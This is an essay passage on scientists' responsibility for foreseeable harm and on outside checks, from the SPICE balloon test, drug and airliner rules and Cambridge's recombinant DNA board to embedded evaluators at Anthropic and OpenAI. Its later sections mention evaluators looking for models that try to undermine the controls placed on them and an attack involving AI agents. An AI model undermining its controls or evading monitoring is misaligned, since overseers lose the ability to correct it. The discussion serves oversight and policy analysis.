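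Douglas argued in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009) that scientists answer for foreseeable harm just as other people do. People are reckless if they knowingly take an unreasonable risk with others' safety, and negligent if they overlook a risk that a reasonable person in their position would have noticed. The commanders of the Castle Bravo test expected dangerous exposures on Ailuk and left the islanders there, so the charge against them would be recklessness. Their defence would be that an improvised evacuation was also dangerous. The forecasters did not know that fallout from the stratosphere would reach the islands. But other scientists had pointed out the gap in the evidence less than three months earlier, so the charge against the forecasters would be negligence.

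Douglas argued that scientists could hand this responsibility to outsiders only if they supervised every laboratory decision that might cause harm. Scientists would then lose the independence they value, so if they want to keep it, they have to think about the consequences themselves.

Many scientists have held the opposite view, that researchers make discoveries and society decides how to use them. In 1947 the physicist Percy Bridgman argued that nobody expects a miner to make sure the iron he digs is never used in an enemy's weapons, and that a scientist who had to control every use of a discovery would have no time to make discoveries. Edward Teller wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1950 that it was not the scientist's job to determine whether the country should build a hydrogen bomb.

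Bridgman's objection succeeds against a duty to prevent all misuse, but Douglas asks scientists to consider only the harm they could reasonably foresee. Teller had a democratic argument for his position, since physicists are not elected. But he did not keep to his own division of labour, because he had spent the autumn of 1949 lobbying for the hydrogen bomb. That division also fails when only the researchers know about a danger, because the public cannot make decisions about a danger it is unaware of. So even if the public should decide which risks to accept, researchers still have to look for the dangers, report them honestly and leave time for a decision.

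### From the first estimate to resignation

A project should begin by asking people with no stake in it to estimate the danger. The builder of the space shuttle's main engines estimated a chance of failure at least a hundred times lower than an independent consultant did. Outsiders can also notice that a safety argument is weak without showing that the project is dangerous. METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic had written in February about the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research, and found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion. METR then reviewed planned changes, which it expected Anthropic to publish.

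Before any results come in, the team should say which result would make it stop. Otherwise it can move the limit to fit whatever it finds, as NASA did with its cracked turbine blades. Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed that threshold. Such a limit protects people only if someone other than the developer can say when the work has reached it.

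Researchers should work in steps small enough for people to survive a failure, with a real chance to stop between them. During those steps, they should disclose their doubts as well as their conclusions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case where a company's doubts did not reach the public. Anthropic announced in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR was allowed to read, the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public statement was defensible. But a reader who saw only that statement would have thought the company was further from 2 than it believed. How to describe a figure like 1.97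 depends on what people will do with the answer, a problem Rudner would have recognised.

Doubts reach outsiders only if the people who have them can speak safely. Allan McDonald, an engineer at the company that built the shuttle's boosters, refused to approve the *Challenger* launch and later told investigators about the argument over it the night before. The company demoted him and restored him only after members of Congress intervened. OpenAI used to threaten departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they agreed never to criticise it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, refused to sign when he left in 2024. After journalists reported on the agreements that May, OpenAI dropped the threat and released former employees from the promise. SB 53, a 2025 California law, forbids large AI developers from punishing staff who report a catastrophic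 danger, but its main protections cover only employees whose job is to deal with such risks.

If a project stops meeting these conditions, its members may have to refuse to continue. Michael Davis urged engineers to refuse projects like Yucca Mountain, and Mitcham suggests making such refusal a professional duty. An engineer who refuses alone can easily be replaced, but replacements would be harder to find if the profession agreed on a standard.

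It is harder to know when to leave a project that one might still improve. Suppose a cautious researcher has a 5 percent chance each year of preventing a mistake that would raise the chance of disaster by one percentage point. On average, that lowers the chance of disaster by 0.05 points a year. But the researcher's ordinary work also speeds up the project, which raises the chance by 0.1 points a year. If nobody would fill the post, the researcher should leave. If a replacement would do the same ordinary work without objecting to anything, leaving raises the chance of disaster by 0.05 points a year. The replaceability argument therefore gives an unusually cautious person a more persuasive reason to stay than it gives someone who would behave like everyone else.

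People who stay tend to overrate their influence, and they have a salary and colleagues to lose. They can guard against this by writing down, when they join, what would make them leave, and giving a copy to someone outside. They should also check whether their objections have led to a result, as when safety staff persuaded OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, or whether they have objected for three years without changing anything.

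Companies face the same choice. Amodei defends Anthropic's place in the race partly by its effect on rivals. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. This is a plausible way to improve an industry from inside, though the only evidence he gives is his own experience. He adds that if Anthropic came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop". He does not say what evidence would convince him, so outsiders could not tell whether that point had been reached.

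### A balloon and two baths of water

A British climate project carried out several of these duties and cancelled its experiment as a result. SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) began in 2010 with about £1.6 million of public money. It studied whether particles high in the atmosphere could cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, as dust from large volcanic eruptions does. A full-scale system might send the particles up a hose attached to a balloon 20 kilometres high. To learn how such a hose would behave in the wind, the team planned to fly a balloon one kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk in October 2011 and spray out about 150 litres of water.

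The research council funding the project made the test pass a stage gate, a checkpoint at which a panel advises whether work may go ahead. The panel included an atmospheric scientist, an engineer, social scientists and someone from an environmental group. Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten, who all worked on the process or studied it closely, list its five criteria in *Developing a Framework for Responsible Innovation* (2013):

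- The team had identified the risks, was managing them, and they were acceptable.
- The test complied with the relevant regulations.
- The team had explained the nature and purpose of the project clearly.
- It had described possible applications and effects, and had a way to keep reviewing them.
- It had a way to find out what the public and other interested groups thought.

In June 2011 the panel judged that the team had met the first two criteria but needed to do more on the other three. In September the team's plans attracted wide press coverage. More than 50 organisations signed a letter asking the government to cancel the test, and the research council postponed it for six months so that the team could consult more people.

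In May 2012 the project's leader, Matthew Watson of Bristol University, announced that the team had called off the test because of problems with governance and intellectual property. There were no agreed rules for research on deploying such a technology. One of the project's investigators and an adviser to the workshop that produced the project had also applied earlier for a patent on a similar delivery system, which raised the suspicion that someone might profit from a publicly funded test. The project's computer modelling and laboratory work continued.

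Some scientists thought it absurd to stop a harmless experiment. The water could not have hurt anyone, and cancelling the test lost information about tethers. But a review limited to physical safety would have approved the test without considering where it might lead, which was what worried people. The campaigners mostly objected to anyone cooling the planet this way, while Watson objected to moving ahead before there were rules.

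The process had faults too. The panel met after the council had funded the project, when refusing was awkward. A stage gate works best before a team has spent its money and announced a date. The panel also did not settle the patent problem before the plans became public, although a simple requirement to declare financial interests at the start might have done so.

### Medicines and aircraft

SPICE's gate was improvised for one experiment. Makers of medicines and aircraft have to pass similar checkpoints by law, and they have to produce the evidence.

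An American company that wants to test a new drug on people must first send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its laboratory and animal results. The company may begin the trial 30 days later unless the agency orders it to wait. Testing typically starts with 20 to 100 volunteers, continues with up to several hundred patients, and ends with as many as a few thousand. In many large trials, an independent committee reviews the results before the company and doctors see them. The committee can advise stopping if the drug is doing harm, or if it is working so well that withholding it from the other patients would be wrong. The researchers normally set the statistical limits for stopping in advance.

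Small steps matter even within a single stage. In March 2006, doctors in London gave an experimental drug called TGN1412 to six healthy men, about ten minutes apart. Within hours all six were critically ill, though they survived. The dose was 1/500 of one that monkeys had tolerated. An official inquiry recommended that doctors in such trials treat one volunteer first and wait to see what happens. If the London doctors had done this, the drug would still have injured the first man, but probably not the other five.

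American rules require makers of large airliners to show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, and that any combination of failures that could cause one is extremely improbable. In practice this means a chance of about one in a billion per hour of flight. Test flights could not prove this, because a billion hours is more than 100,000 years. Engineers instead calculate the probability from the failure rates of parts, so the main danger, as with the collider reports, is a mistake in the analysis.

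Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and assumed that pilots would quickly correct any error. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the safety checking to Boeing employees, and Congress tightened the rules for this delegation in 2020. The crashes are a warning against letting a company's own staff certify its work, even where the law places the burden of proof on the company.

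Neither industry has to prove that its products are perfectly safe. Regulators approve cancer drugs with severe side effects because untreated cancer is worse. Both systems also depend on having time to learn from failures, and their rules grew stricter after disasters. In the United States, drug makers have had to show evidence of safety since 1938, the year after a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. Regulators of a technology that could kill everyone would have to set the standard before the first disaster. No American agency has to approve the training of a frontier model, so developers mostly decide what evidence to provide and what standard it must meet.

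### Who gets to define the problem

Requiring developers to show that their technology is safe does not settle who decides what they must show. Biologists decided this for themselves at the Asilomar meeting of 1975. Benjamin Hurlbut, who studies science and democracy at Arizona State University, argues in *Remembering the Future* (2015) that they defined the problem for everyone else. They treated it as a question of whether modified bacteria might escape from a laboratory, which experts could answer, and left biological weapons and human genetic engineering off the agenda. By the time the public joined the discussion, it was mostly about containment. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium.

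An essay for the meeting's fiftieth anniversary, excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, argues that when scientists govern themselves, they may win the public's acquiescence and keep their autonomy for a while, but that self-governance has eventually caused "reactive distrust".

The biologists kept the agenda narrow because they had less than four days, and they would probably not have agreed on anything if they had also had to settle the future of human genetics. When He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, there was still no international agreement on how to handle the questions the biologists had left out.

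People in Cambridge, Massachusetts, soon got to decide for themselves. In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory for moderately hazardous recombinant DNA experiments. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings that June and July, where prominent biologists argued on both sides. The city council asked for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments and later extended it. The city also appointed a review board of residents, which included a nurse, a doctor, an engineer and a businessman who had once been mayor, but nobody who did recombinant DNA research.

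The board heard about 75 hours of evidence and required scientists for and against the work to question each other, much as in a trial. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended allowing the research under the federal rules and some added by the board, such as more checks on whether the bacteria could survive outside the laboratory and a city committee to oversee the work. The board wrote that the pursuit of knowledge could not justify exposing the public to risk "unless an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks". The council made the recommendations law in February.

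The residents reached much the same conclusion as the experts had, with somewhat stricter safeguards, although many scientists had expected them to panic. Many biotechnology companies later set up in Cambridge, partly because its rules were clear. The case is a limited model. The city asked the board about health and safety, so the board too left most of Hurlbut's wider questions alone. The board could also decide for only one city, though an accident could have affected others.

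The usual reply is that officials and the public know too little about a new technology, or move too slowly, to control it. Cambridge is good evidence against the claim that they know too little, because people without special training understood the dispute once both sides had explained it. But biologists had published nearly all the relevant science, so the board could see it. Much of the evidence about frontier AI is confidential, and governments have struggled to build enough expertise to test the systems. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* criticized the condition of official testing in 2026. Governments also compete with companies for the few people who understand the subject. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, objected that a former AI adviser to the prime minister had taken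 a lobbying job at Anthropic while still chairing a public research agency.

Speed is the harder problem. Cambridge took about eight months to go from its first hearing to a law, and AI companies now release several models in that time. A review that started from scratch for each model would always be late. One solution is the 30-day rule used for drug trials, in which a permanent agency works to a deadline and the developer may proceed if it hears no objection. Amodei's proposed wait for new models would work similarly. If the harm could be irreversible, though, requiring the developer to wait for approval would be safer, because an understaffed agency may let a deadline pass without doing the review.

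### Can AI companies check themselves?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) argues that the AI industry should not set its own pace. He accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but thinks commercial ambition outweighs his concern, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Karpf also thinks that every part of Amodei's plan benefits Anthropic, and that the company could revise any part that hindered it.

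Anthropic did later delay training its next model, at some cost, and Amodei has since set out principles for a law that would bind his company too. Both actions make Karpf's harshest suspicions less likely to be right. But his main point doesn't depend on anyone's motives. A promise that a company can withdraw gives the public little protection when keeping it would be expensive.

Karpf's criticism applies most directly to the first step of Amodei's plan, which was to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Karpf answers that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it. He also doubts that evaluators could stay independent when Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at about $400,000. In his view, they would either be outmatched or eventually apply for jobs there. He thinks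 the better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

Still, there are good reasons to want evaluators inside the companies. Outside testers used to receive a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents involved came from a much earlier stage of development. The danger also depends on things nobody can learn from the model alone, such as whether a company's monitoring covers every place where its agents work.

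Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outsiders access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and desks. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can make them remove information in a few categories fixed in advance, such as customers' data, legal advice and details of how its models are built. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

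These terms are better than those for METR's study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. Those terms let Anthropic remove anything that was not already public. METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had used this right, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The team was small for the job. Bot Mutiny reports that it amounted to about two and a half full-time people, who held about fifteen interviews.

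Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access, but OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a defined task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will search OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for misbehaviour that the company's tests missed. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

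Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the access falls short of what Altman promised. Many safety researchers agree, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. This rule keeps Apollo from reporting rumours as findings, but it also weakens one of the main advantages of working on site, which is hearing what worries staff. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can still report the refusal.

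The company also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding that the company had misled people about a risk, since a delay would help only the company.

The evaluators' independence is a separate issue from what they are allowed to see. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for this work, only access and free use of the models. That weakens the comparison with Arthur Andersen, which earned tens of millions of dollars a year from Enron. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which may slow the movement of staff that Karpf predicts.

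But evaluators can depend on a company without being paid by it. Gyges (2026) points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that METR shares a building with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), based on work with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, acknowledges that METR's need for good relations with the companies influenced its methods and some of its judgments. Even so, METR has published findings unfavorable to Anthropic, including the possibility that the company had crossed its own threshold. These findings count against the charge that METR is merely a shield, though outsiders can't know what it left out.

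Outsiders cannot easily check the evaluators either. In November the House of Commons business committee asked Anthropic for the complete version of METR's study. Pip White, who runs the company's British and Irish business, refused on 4 December because the missing information was commercially sensitive, but accepted that leaving it out "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and arguing that a good reason not to publish something is no reason to keep it from a parliamentary committee (Byrne 2026). He seems right, provided the committee can keep the copy secure, because parliaments routinely handle secrets and the committee does not compete with Anthropic.

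British officials have also found that voluntary access to AI models can stop. *USA* (UK Parliament, 2026), a written answer of 3 December, records the government's view that its AI Security Institute has strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic, and tests the world's most capable models before release. Three months earlier, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute.

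Embedded evaluators cannot stop a training run. They can publish their findings, and a company may change course to avoid embarrassment, but it may also decide to accept the embarrassment. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists influence on development decisions among its conditions, warning that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight. Amodei's proposed law would help by making evaluators compulsory and giving a public agency the authority to hold a model back.

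But authority is of little use if officials hesitate to use it. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors at the Federal Reserve had 31 unresolved findings against it, about three times the average for similar banks. The supervisors had the access and legal powers that AI evaluators lack, and they had identified many of the bank's weaknesses. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they had not acted forcefully enough to make the bank fix those weaknesses.
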